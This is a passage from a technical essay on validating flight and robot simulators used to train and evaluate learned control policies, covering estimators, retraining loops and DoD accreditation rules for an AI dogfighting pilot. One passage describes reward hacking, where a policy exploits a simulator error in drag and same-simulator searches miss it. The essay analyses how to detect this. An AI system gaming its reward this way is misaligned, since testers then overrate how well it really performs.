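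| Same, general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| Same, three of the four positions | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

At intersections, the 138 pairs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. The correlation between simulated and real results was high, probably partly because the simulator rebuilt its scenes from recordings of real drives. A vehicle that passed close by in reality would usually pass close by in simulation too. In a dogfight, the opponent's path depends on what the policy does, so the correlation is likely to be lower.

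For the four-legged robot, Luo, Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. But they could not reuse the network's 50 training pairs in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

With SureSim, the 90 percent confidence interval for the first policy's average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. Each of the 60 real trials was an average of five runs with one object, so the test took 300 real runs. The measured variances suggest that nearly half the trials could have been avoided. SureSim avoids fewer because its intervals are wider, which keeps them valid for any sample size and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. The intervals in *Sim2Val* rely on a variance estimated from the pairs. When the SureSim team tried them on two versions of a simulator, the intervals sometimes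 contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level, especially with many extra simulated runs.

The last two rows of the table involve the same policy and simulator. The policy did worse from the fourth starting position in both simulation and reality, which seems to have produced most of the correlation. From the other three positions, its real score averaged 98 percent, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. A correlation measured on one set of starting positions may therefore not hold for another.

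*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains for two policies that grasp a letter-shaped block. Each policy's success rate was estimated three times, each time using 20 pairs and 1,000 extra simulated runs. Correcting the simulation reduced the spread of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for one policy and from 5.8 to 2.9 for the other. But the paper's counts of matching and differing outcomes give correlations of only 0.32 and 0.48. Correlations this low, with the paper's weight of 1, should make the estimates slightly less precise than real runs alone, with spreads of about 12 and 11 points. Even the best weight would be expected to reduce the number of real runs needed by only about 10 and 23 percent. Three estimates are too few to measure a spread, so the reported gains need to be reproduced before anyone relies on them.

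### Why a good simulator can have a weak correlation

Many published correlations, such as the 0.98 and 0.99 that *DREAM* (2026) reports for two robot tasks, compare the average success rates of different policies. The estimator depends instead on the correlation between paired simulated and real runs of a single policy. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting the starting conditions from which a particular policy will fail.

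Even a perfect simulator can produce results that have zero correlation with the paired real results. This happens when the policy is equally likely to win from every start and random gusts decide each fight. The simulated win rate is then exactly right, but the team can confirm it only as precisely as its real flights alone allow. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) proves a similar limit for training, where no weight can reduce the variance below the real system's own randomness.

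A team can at least remove the randomness that comes from the simulator. For each real start, SureSim averages simulated runs from 20 slightly different positions, and it uses the same random seed for the policy in both settings. Scoring progress instead of success may help more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this cut the number of real trials needed to compare policies by about 45 percent. In the pursuit, the team could record the damage each aircraft takes instead of only who wins.

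### One policy and one set of starts

The estimate applies to one frozen policy and one distribution of starts, opponents and weather. The robot policy in *Sim-as-eval* failed every simulated attempt but nearly always succeeded in reality. It would have needed a correction of 94 percentage points, which paired runs of other policies could not have supplied. To choose among policies, *AnyRank* (2026) treats simulated results as prior information that may be wrong and gives more real trials to policies that are hard to tell apart. It needed up to 50 percent fewer real trials than earlier rigorous methods.

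The team must also draw the real starts at random from the same distribution as the extra simulated ones. Test points chosen to expose simulator errors break this rule because they overrepresent the starts where the simulator does badly. The team can correct for this by giving less weight to starts it was more likely to choose, but only if every start had some chance of being chosen. As with any live test, the team must count fights that a safety pilot ends early.

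### Using data from other policies

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not require exact pairs. A neural network trained on data from simulators, earlier policies or other places predicts the real result from the starting scene, and this prediction replaces S in the estimator. If those data are misleading, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, provided that the team has real results for the current policy and uses separate results to train the network and to correct its predictions.

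One test used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving. Data from five earlier driving policies helped to evaluate a sixth on 200 runs and reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4 percent. Luo, Watson and colleagues reduced the variance by 15 to 20 percent when they used data from the United States to help evaluate a policy in Germany. They also reduced it for a real robot that stacks blocks, using 100 real runs and 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy.

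Marginalized importance sampling needs no real runs of the new policy at all. It takes recordings of another policy and gives each step a weight w, the density ratio between the new policy's real visited states and the recordings:

predicted reward per step = average over recorded steps of (w × reward)

Ordinary importance sampling instead weights each whole run by the product of the probability ratios for its actions. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions, the weight is about 14,000 after two seconds of flight, and a few runs largely determine the average. The marginalized version avoids this product, but it has to learn w without real-world samples from the new policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that algorithms often learn such ratios together with value functions, using each to check the other.

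The two-factor method of Katdare and colleagues, described earlier, makes w easier to learn. In 2023 they also tested it on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and making a two-legged robot run. They created a stand-in for reality by changing quantities such as gravity or the length of a robot's links. These changes typically put the simulator's own predictions off by 9 to 45 percent. The method reduced the squared error by factors of about 26 to 40,000, far more than the factor of 2.6 on the real robot arm. Its estimates varied a lot, and it did not provide confidence intervals. A team could use the method to decide which policies to fly, but would still need flights to establish a win rate.

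### Rare failures

Neither pairing nor reweighting can make up for failures that nobody has observed. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) calculates that estimating a small probability p to within 10 percent of its value takes about 400 ÷ p independent runs, or 400,000 runs for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 fights. If those runs had to be real fights, a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated results would reduce the number needed to 76,000.

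The team has a 96 percent chance of seeing no such failure in 40 flights. If none occurs and the simulator omits the stall that causes it, every real and simulated run succeeds, and the formula gives zero for both the failure rate and its standard error. But 40 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 7 percent.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. The paper proposes starting more runs from risky situations, then giving those runs less weight in the average. This takes fewer runs if the team knows which situations are risky, but a team relying on a simulator without stalls would choose the wrong ones.

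### The right result from the wrong physics

A simulator can also predict results well for the wrong reasons. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot policy succeeded at one task in all real trials and in 80 percent of simulated ones, "but in different ways".

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports such a case in a car. The learned controller performs a J-turn, in which the car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives away forward. The car turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees in two real trials, compared with an average of 181.6 degrees in successful simulated runs. The simulator would have appeared accurate in both trials under a paired estimate based on whether the car completes the turn.

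But the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times that of the real car, while its body rolled about a tenth as much. The real car was slower, which explains part of the difference in acceleration but not the difference in roll, since a car that accelerates harder sideways should lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. If engineers retrained the controller to turn faster, this simulator could reward maneuvers that would tip over a real car.

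## Correcting the simulator and retraining the policy

When flights show that the simulator is wrong in states the policy visits, the team can correct it there and retrain. Retraining produces a different policy, however, and the team's evidence about the simulator comes from states the old policy visited.

Suppose 40 test flights show that the pursuit simulator understates drag in hard turns, and engineers correct it. The simulated aircraft now loses as much speed in hard turns as the real one, so the retrained policy makes fewer of them. It slows down and waits for the opponent to overshoot, so low, slow flight rises from 5 to 30 percent of its steps. Only one of the 40 flights, or 2.5 percent of the data, tested low, slow flight, so the density ratio there is 12. If the simulator also overstates thrust at low speed, the new policy benefits from that error instead of the drag error.

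This is likely to happen often, because each correction removes a false advantage from a region the team has measured, so those that remain are mostly in regions it has not measured.

The measurements from the 40 flights are still accurate, so the team should compare them with the corrected simulator to check whether the new drag values have made it less accurate in gentle turns.

### An algorithm for the loop

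Control engineers have long alternated between testing a controller and refitting their model. Ross and Bagnell turned this practice into an algorithm with a performance guarantee. The algorithm needs access to the real system and an exploration distribution ν, which supplies varied states and actions, such as those from an expert's flights.

1. Choose an initial model and compute the best policy for it.
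2. Toss a coin. On heads, run the current policy in the real system, ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, and record the last step. On tails, draw a state and action from ν and record what the real system does next.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are m new recordings, about half of them from the current policy.
4. Add them to the recordings from all earlier rounds.
5. Fit a new model to the whole collection and compute the best policy for it.
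6. Return to step 2, and stop after N rounds.

The random stopping gives early steps more weight, to match the discount factor γ. A flight-test team would keep every step of a run because it would need all the data. At the end, the user can choose the best-performing of the N policies or pick one at random before each run.

In the notation of the fixed-data bound, the guarantee is

C(π_best) ≤ C(π′) + ε_opt + c_π′ × H × (ε_model + ε_regret)

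- π_best is the policy with the lowest real cost among those the algorithm produced, and π′ is again any comparison policy.
- ε_opt is how much better π′ does than the trained policies inside the models, averaged over the rounds.
- c_π′ is the largest density ratio between π′ and the exploration data, and H is the same scaling factor as before.
- ε_model is the one-step error of the best single model of the chosen kind, averaged over the data from all rounds.
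- ε_regret is the additional error of the models the algorithm actually used. With a suitable fitting method, it approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, typically in proportion to 1/√N.

The fixed-data bound also contained c_π̂, the density ratio of the learned policy, which could be infinite. It disappears here because half of each round's data come from the policy itself:

ρ = ½ν + ½d_π

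For one round, the model's errors in predicting the costs of π and π′ add up to at most ½H × (error over d_π + c_π′ × error over ν). Since c_π′ is at least 1, this is no more than c_π′ × H × (error over ρ). The algorithm collects data wherever the policy goes, so the data include every region the policy visits often. The ratio c_π′ remains in the bound because the algorithm is not guaranteed to match a policy whose states it rarely explores.

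This argument is about errors on new data. In each round, engineers fit the model before its policy collects the recordings, so the recordings are a fair test of that model until they are used to fit the next one. A flight-test team can run the same test by comparing every new flight with the current simulator before correcting it.

Either the algorithm finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen kind fits the accumulated data. If no model fits, adjusting the parameters further won't help, and engineers have to add a missing effect to the simulator, such as stall. This guarantee doesn't cover safety. Each round requires running a policy whose behavior the current model may predict badly, which is a serious obstacle with a crewed aircraft.

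### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. Learning to hover from fixed data worked with only one of three data sources in each test condition, while the iterative method worked with all three. Both methods received the same amount of data, so quantity does not explain the difference. Each got 100 recorded steps per round, for 50 rounds when the controls responded immediately and 100 rounds when they responded one step late. The delay was a demanding test because the linear models could not represent it.

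The iterative method also produced a controller that hovered better than the expert controller. Engineers had derived the expert from an approximation that was accurate near the hover point, but strong random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. The learned model was more accurate in the states where the helicopter spent its time.

In a harder maneuver, the helicopter had to fly four circles with its nose pointing at the center. Over 100 rounds of 500 steps each, the iterative method again did better than using fixed data from any of the sources.

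An older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used expert data only in the first round and data from its own policies after that. Its performance improved at first and then plateaued, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of further exploration data. In the pursuit, this would be a reason to keep including some human-flown or scripted maneuvers in every round. All of these results are averages over 20 repetitions, but the "real" helicopter was also simulated.

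### Learning only the remaining error

Engineers who already have a good simulator can keep its equations and learn a residual, a correction for the remaining error, instead of refitting the whole simulator.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They first trained a policy in simulation and flew it around the track for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. From these flights they learned two corrections:

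- **Motion.** For any simulated state and thrust command, the program finds the five most similar recorded ones, averages the errors in acceleration there, and adds the result to the simulated acceleration. The data set contained 800 to 1,000 samples.
- **Sensing.** A statistical model generates realistic errors in the drone's estimates of its own position, speed and attitude, which drift when fast flight blurs the camera images.

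The team then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator for a fifth as many steps as in the original training. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or sensing, this policy completed the track, while policies trained without the corrections, including one trained with domain randomization, could not finish a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because only their method had real data. The other methods improved when they also received the sensing data, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

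Fifty seconds of recorded flight were enough partly because a race track keeps the drone in a narrow set of states. The five nearest recordings always supply a correction, even when they are far from the drone's current state. If a policy left the recorded states, little data would support its corrections, as when an aircraft flies beyond the last entry in an aerodynamic table.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, corrected the commands instead of the resulting motion. Their humanoid robot imitates athletic movements such as kicks and jumps. The corrected simulator is

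s′ = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

where Δ is a neural network. During its training, the simulator starts from a recorded real state, applies the recorded command plus Δ, and rewards the network when the next state is close to the recorded one. A penalty keeps the corrections small. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands. The team then fixes Δ, retrains the policy in the corrected simulator, and runs the new policy on the robot without Δ.

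A full correction for all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements. Motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection, so Gao and colleagues corrected only four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. On the real robot, the average error in body position fell from 61 to 50 millimeters for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimeters for a one-legged balancing movement that was not in the correction data. These results are encouraging but cover only two movements, and the tests on the real robot did not include other correction methods.

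The comparison with other methods used a second simulator as the target. One alternative, which added a learned correction directly to the next state, reduced the error of a one-second replay from 81 to 68 millimeters. But policies retrained with it completed only 83 percent of the medium movements and 67 percent of the hard ones, while uncorrected policies completed them all. As with the fine-tuned ANYmal simulators, the more accurate replay did not lead to better policies. Correcting the commands instead reduced the replay error to 38 millimeters, and the retrained policies completed every movement.

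Correcting the commands sent to a simulator can only produce motions that some command could have caused in the original simulator. For example, if the simulated wing cannot stall, no change to the stick commands will make it stall.

### Matching distributions instead of runs

Both methods need a precise record of the real state at every moment. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid this by comparing how often measurements occur instead of when. They use only joint positions, joint speeds and the policy's commands, all of which a four-legged robot can record without outside cameras. For each measurement, they sort the simulated and real values and compute

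distance = average over i of |i-th smallest simulated value − i-th smallest real value|

They average these distances over the joints and add up the results for positions, speeds and commands. A search program then adjusts the simulator, reruns the same policy and keeps the changes that reduce the total.

The method tolerates timing errors well. In a simulated test with random forces and misaligned recordings, Dao and Fern estimated six friction and inertia values. At the highest noise level, the average error was 19 percent with their method and 86 percent when they compared the same measurements moment by moment. But the method loses information by ignoring the order of events. In the pursuit, a simulator could reproduce the right amount of time at each speed and angle of attack but get the sequence of maneuvers wrong.

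For the real robot, the correction was a small neural network for each affected joint that added torque to the motor's output. The data came from 64 four-second runs, a little over four minutes in total. In one test, the team tied a spring to a rear leg. When commanded to move forward at 1 meter per second for four seconds, the robot ended 2.0 meters short of its target with the original policy and 0.18 meters short with the retrained one. The retrained policy also succeeded at moving sideways in a direction where the original had failed outright.

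In the second test, the robot walked on its hind legs. Its worst forward drift, during a sideways walk, fell from 1.2 to 0.2 meters. However, its forward error when turning in one direction rose from zero to 0.25 meters. The team measured these distances by hand, to within about 5 centimeters.

The method did not work on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever its policy tried to make it walk backward. The recordings therefore contained no successful backward walking, and the team could not find a correction that reproduced the falls. Retrained policies kept failing in the same way. Adding the falls to the data would not have helped, because a robot can fall in many ways, and the search can match such data by making the simulated robot fall for an unrelated reason.

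A team would face a similar problem if its dogfighting policy always lost control in the same maneuver. The team would first need data from just before the loss of control, which it might collect by approaching the maneuver in small steps.

### What is public about the X-62A

Teams working on the X-62A have repeatedly flown learned pilots, changed the software and flown again. The first campaign, in December 2022, had 12 flights, according to The Aviationist. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours of flight under AI control. DARPA acknowledged differences from simulation after some of these flights. In an Air Force Research Laboratory article, an official called it critical to fly the agents to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights", and said the team could update the agents with flight data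 and fly them again within hours.

The dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. It is unclear from this total how many of the changes corrected a difference between simulation and flight. The aircraft began with defensive maneuvers and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, coming within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

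Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) gives the most specific example. The company, which supplied one of the agents, found that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, pilots judged the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot, and suggested limiting its closing speed based on its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

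This changed how the policy trained but may have left the simulator unchanged. If a simulator error had made fast approaches look good, the error would still be there, and the policy could benefit from it in a maneuver the limit doesn't cover.

The next published case is Have Remy, a missile-evasion test that Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) dates to late 2025. The missile was simulated, but the aircraft flew the evasive maneuvers itself. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the aircraft pulled just under 6 g while staying above its minimum speed.

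According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), the agent trained on billions of simulated missions and flew more than 100 test points. Engineers recreated its real behavior in simulation and tested updates within hours. They also used monitoring algorithms to check how well the agents' performance in flight matched their performance in simulation. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust" but does not publish the monitoring results. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the process of flying and retraining was repeated or happened only once.

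Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a later series of eight flights with 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target. The agent used targeting information from a real sensor, so errors in a simulated sensor could now affect its performance too.

None of these accounts gives the size of the differences between simulation and flight, such as the error in speed or angle of attack, or compares a simulated win rate with a live one. Shield AI lists goals for its agent, such as a kill rate above 90 percent when attacking, but not the rate in flight. The teams may well have measured these differences and kept the results secret. Outsiders can tell that the agents flew safely and did their tasks, but not how accurate the simulators were or whether the corrections made them more accurate.

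### When the loop has settled

A team can stop correcting and retraining when the policy's visited states have stopped moving and new real runs agree with the simulator. To measure movement, it can compare the share of steps in each group of states before and after retraining:

shift = ½ × sum over groups of |new share − old share|

In the pursuit, three successive policies might look like this:

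| Group | First policy | Second policy | Third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle turns | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| Hard turns | 38% | 16% | 18% |
| Low, slow flight | 5% | 30% | 29% |
| Close head-on passes | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The first retraining shifts 26 percent of the steps and the second only 2 percent. To judge whether 2 percent is small, the team can train several policies in the same simulator from different random starting values. If these policies differ from one another by 3 percent, the latest correction had no detectable effect on where the policy goes. The team should also compare each policy with one from several rounds earlier, because ten shifts of 2 percent in the same direction could add up to 20 percent.

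Ross and Bagnell's guarantee applies to the best policy or to the average over all rounds, so the last policy could be worse. But if the distributions of states visited by the later policies all stay within a shift of 2 percent from one fixed distribution, the last policy's cost will eventually exceed the average by at most about 4, where the maximum cost is 100 (γ = 0.99, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step). Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee that the visited states will settle in this way.

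Swift's policy changed little after a second round of correction. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the retrained policy, used those flights to correct the simulator again, and trained a new policy. In simulation, the two policies differed by only 0.09 meters in distance from the gate centers and 0.02 seconds in lap time. The fixed order of gates limited where the drone could fly, so a dogfighting policy, which has no such constraint, might need more rounds.

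A policy can settle into visiting the same states while the simulator is still wrong about them, as Digit's repeated falls show. This is especially likely if the data contain nothing from those states or the simulator cannot represent the missing effect. The team therefore needs to check the simulator against real runs of the latest policy that engineers have not used for any correction. It should compare simulated and real motion in each group of states as well as the results, because results alone are a weak test. If the simulator predicts a win rate of 72 percent, chance alone could move the win rate over 40 real flights by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

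Repeating the test until the simulator passes makes the test weaker still. Suppose the simulator overstates the win rate by 15 points and the corrections don't fix this. If the team accepts any result within 14 points of the prediction, this simulator will pass about 40 percent of the time. Over five rounds, it has a 92 percent chance of passing at least once. When a simulator first passes, the team should leave it and the policy unchanged and fly another 40 fights. The faulty simulator would have only about a 40 percent chance of passing this extra test.

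## What a defense accreditation can say about a simulator and a policy

After a simulator passes such a test, someone must still decide whether its results can count in the official evaluation of a weapon. In US operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its military users under realistic conditions, the operational test agencies decide this, and they normally have to accredit a simulator before its "runs for record", the simulated runs whose results go into the evaluation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out the procedure. It doesn't mention learned policies or the states they visit, but several of its rules are relevant to both.

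Under the manual, an agency accredits a simulator for an intended use in a region of the operational envelope. The validation plan must describe how much of the envelope live data will cover and which conditions the tests will vary. Programs use experimental design techniques, such as space-filling designs, to choose the type and amount of data. They should collect live data to minimize extrapolation, and a lack of live data in part of the envelope may prevent accreditation there. Programs cannot validate a simulator with data used to create, fit or train it.

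The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had not amended the manual by July 2026. Its *DoW Manuals & Publications* lists the manual with its original date of December 9, 2024, and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no later change to the parent instruction either.

### Scenario conditions and states reached

The manual does not specify which variables make up an operational envelope. Engineers normally describe one by scenario conditions, which the test team sets before a run. For an aircraft, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives an altitude range, a cruising speed range and permissible weather as an example. In the pursuit, the conditions might be a start at 20,000 feet and 350 knots against a particular type of opponent.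 They do not include the angle of attack ten seconds later, because that depends on the policy's actions.

Suppose human pilots fly 40 validation flights, with starts spread evenly over the altitudes, speeds and opponent types in the envelope. The flights cover the scenario conditions well, but only 2.5 percent of the recorded steps come from low, slow flight, where the simulator gets 5 percent of steps wrong, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. Suppose the first two policies from the retraining example then fly from the same starts against the same opponents.

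| | Steps in low, slow flight | Density ratio there | Wrong steps overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation flights | 2.5% | – | 0.22% |
| First policy | 5% | 2 | 0.35% |
| Retrained policy | 30% | 12 | 1.6% |

If the agency accepts at most 0.5 percent wrong steps, the simulator is good enough for the first policy but not for the second. The average over the validation flights is below the limit, so if the agency relied on that average, it would accredit the simulator for both. A denser grid of starting conditions would not help if the pilots kept flying as before.

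### What the wording allows

A test team could address this under the current rules. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines a "specific intended use" as a detailed statement that includes the class of problems and how the user will apply the simulator. "Estimating how often policy version 3 beats these six opponents" fits that definition better than "supporting the evaluation of air combat". Manual 5000.102 does not require a region of the envelope to be defined by scenario conditions alone, so a team could define one by angle of attack, speed and the policy's own commands.

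The manual also requires live data to be "directly comparable" to the runs for record. If the policy flies those runs, a team would struggle to defend using recordings of pilots who never entered the same states. The manual allows the compared quantities to vary over time, so the team can check the angle of attack throughout a maneuver as well as who won. The plan must also describe any condition that the tests hold fixed but that could significantly influence the results, and the policy version is one such condition.

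The manual includes none of the steps that would make this routine: running the policy to find the region, weighting coverage by how often the policy visits each state, or reaching a minimum coverage. The minimum record in Instruction 5000.61 includes the version of the simulator and its data, but not the version of the software under test.

A program could arguably treat the policy as part of the simulator, because the manual covers simulations with software in the loop, where the system's actual software runs inside the simulation. Retraining would then create a new version of the simulator, which the version control plan would have to address. The program could just as well treat the policy as the system under test and leave the accreditation in place after retraining. The manual requires a review of whether earlier validation applies to the intended use, but it doesn't list retraining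 as a reason for a review.

Some of the manual's wording favors broad coverage. Live and simulated tests should span as much of the operational space as possible, and the only experimental design the manual names is a space-filling one. But it gives that design as an example, and adds that the needs of the evaluation will generally determine the simulated test points. A team can therefore justify concentrating its flights in the states the policy visits, but it has to provide that justification itself.

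### What the rules for AI add

The Department of Defense's companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-reward training that produces policies like the one in the pursuit. The July 2026 list shows no change to this manual either. Manual 5000.102 has no such exclusion, so it still applies to a simulator used in the operational testing of a learned pilot.

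A program could follow parts of Manual 5000.101 voluntarily. The manual requires test plans to state when and how often developers train their models, and what testing and validation that training requires. It also suggests measuring how closely a test data set represents the real operating environment. This resembles coverage, but it concerns the data used to test the AI. For simulators, the manual refers readers to 5000.102 and focuses accreditation on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment. Readers of both manuals could misread the term "validation dataset", which in 5000.101 means data that developers use to tune the AI model, not data kept apart from fitting.

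The two guidebooks from 2025 offer advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning and simulator accreditation to later editions. Its most relevant remark, in a footnote on validating simulators with little live data, is that the available methods cannot validate regions where there is no live data and the system's behavior may be highly nonlinear. A stall in a region that nobody has flown is an example.

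Testers following the guidebook should also detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. But the automated search tools it describes for finding such deficiencies rely on an accredited simulated environment. If the policy earns its reward from an error in the simulated drag, a search in the same simulator will compute the same wrong drag and may find nothing unusual. A team would have to check the simulator in the states the policy visits before relying on these tools.

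The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines coverage by input conditions, such as weather, terrain and threats, and calls these conditions the "state space" when they occur in a simulation. A program using this definition could report full coverage of the state space without recording any angles of attack. The guidebook also recommends searching for places where simulated behavior changes rapidly and using them to choose areas for real-world tests. That search could also include the states reached during a run.

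### An illustrative statement

The table shows what a policy-specific accreditation statement could contain for the third policy in the retraining example, whose visited states had settled. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Estimate how often the policy beats six named opponents, from starts at 15,000–25,000 feet and 300–400 knots |
| Versions | Policy 3, simulator 7.2 and safety limiter 2.1, each identified by a code computed from its files |
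| Visited region | 50% gentle turns, 18% hard turns, 29% low, slow flight and 3% close head-on passes, leaving out the excluded states below |
| How the team computed it | 20,000 simulated fights with drag, thrust and control delay varied within their uncertainty, then checked against real flights |
| Coverage | 60 flights never used for fitting: 15, 18, 24 and 3 in the four groups. Largest density ratio 2.0; effective sample size 45 flights |
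| Measured error in motion | Average speed error after two seconds: 1, 2, 4 and 3 knots in the four groups |
| Measured error in results | Win rate overstated by 5 percentage points in 40 further paired fights (95% interval: understated by 9 to overstated by 19) |
| Excluded states | Angles of attack above 35 degrees, passes closer than 500 feet and flight below 5,000 feet; 9% of simulated runs enter at least one |
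| What voids it | Any change to the policy, simulator, limiter, flight control software or opponents, or real flights entering excluded states significantly more often than predicted |

Instruction 5000.61 already requires a record of the simulator's version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data sources, the limitations and the decision. The main additions are the policy version, the region of states the policy visits, coverage measured against that region, and the condition that voids the statement.

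The policy may still enter excluded states during the runs for record. Suppose it does so in 90 of 1,000 simulated fights and wins 655 of the other 910. Dropping the 90 fights would give a win rate of 72 percent, but they may be the most dangerous ones. The team should report a range from 65.5 percent, if the policy loses all 90, to 74.5 percent, if it wins them all. Even this range depends on the simulator correctly predicting which fights enter the excluded states.

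The measured errors also limit what the agency can approve. If the program requires a win rate of 70 percent and the simulator might overstate the rate by 19 points, a prediction of 74 percent does not show that the policy meets the requirement. The agency could refuse accreditation for that use and still accredit the simulator for a less demanding one, such as choosing which maneuvers to test next.

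After retraining, the team would rerun the simulated fights and compare the states the new policy visits with those the old policy visited. In the earlier example, the first retraining changed the visited states so much that the team would need new flights. The second hardly changed them, so the agency could reissue the entries on motion without new flights, provided that the new policy does not enter excluded states more often and uses no new maneuver within the groups. The entry on results would not apply to the new policy, because it came from fights the old policy flew.

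### Cost, change and secrecy

Supporting a statement like this is expensive. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that building and accrediting simulators for AI-enabled systems could be lengthy, complex and costly. The example uses 100 flights, nearly five times as many as the 21 in the X-62A's 2023 dogfight campaign. Flying several fights per sortie would save money, but the results would be less independent.

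A program that can afford only 20 flights can still fill in the table, and the agency will see how little evidence there is for each group. Computing the visited region takes simulated runs, which are cheap compared with flights. Instruction 5000.61 also lets programs balance the effort against the importance and risk of the decision. A full statement makes sense for a policy that flies the runs for record, but not for every policy that training produces.

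Finding people to do the work may be harder. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a watchdog's finding that, because of workforce cuts, weapons reach their users with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects cuts to its independent testing office to save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes. Under Manual 5000.102, this office reviews the validation plans and reports of the programs it oversees. Repeated reviews after retraining would add to its work, so there is good reason to automate the comparison of visited states and call on reviewers only when the comparison fails.

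Policies also change faster than agencies issue documents. The program can freeze the policy for runs for record, so that the statement applies to one fixed version. This does not work for a policy that keeps learning in service. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes test results for such a system as only a snapshot. The program would have to freeze each update before release, or rely on a safety limiter to keep the aircraft within states the team has validated.

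Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because the table would be useful to an enemy. The visited region reveals the policy's tactics, and the excluded states suggest where to lure it. Manual 5000.102 requires programs to protect reports that reveal an exploitable advantage, vulnerability or shortfall. But the manual also covers systems under special access controls, so classification does not exempt a program from validation. The accrediting agency can use the full table, while a less restricted version gives only the policy version, the intended use and whether coverage met the agreed limit. Outsiders would be unable to check the evidence behind that version, and they have even less information now that the public testing reports have ended, so they would have to rely on the reviewers who can see all of it.

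### Accrediting the whole envelope instead

Some engineers would rather accredit the simulator for its whole envelope because policies change. Evidence chosen for one policy may be of little use for the next one, and a program under pressure might keep using the old accreditation. If the simulator is accurate throughout the envelope, it will be accurate in whichever of those states the next policy visits.

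This would be the safer choice if a team could establish such accuracy. A team often can for a transport aircraft in steady flight, because a few variables describe the flight and the response changes smoothly between test points. The pursuit has thirty dimensions, and no affordable number of flights could establish such accuracy there. In practice, an accreditation for the whole envelope would rest on flights at a limited set of scenario conditions, and the retrained policy in the example shows how those flights can miss the states that matter.

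The argument for breadth does apply to the simulator's parts. Where live data are scarce, Manual 5000.102 allows teams to break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. A program could validate the engine, the aerodynamics and the sensors over as much of the envelope as possible, and keep that evidence each time it retrains the policy. The policy-specific statement would then supplement that evidence by covering the states where the parts interact or the general evidence is limited.

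If an agency accredits only the envelope, it should state in the limitations that the accreditation does not cover a policy until the team has compared the states that policy visits with the validation data. The existing rules already require a list of limitations, so this would add only one sentence.
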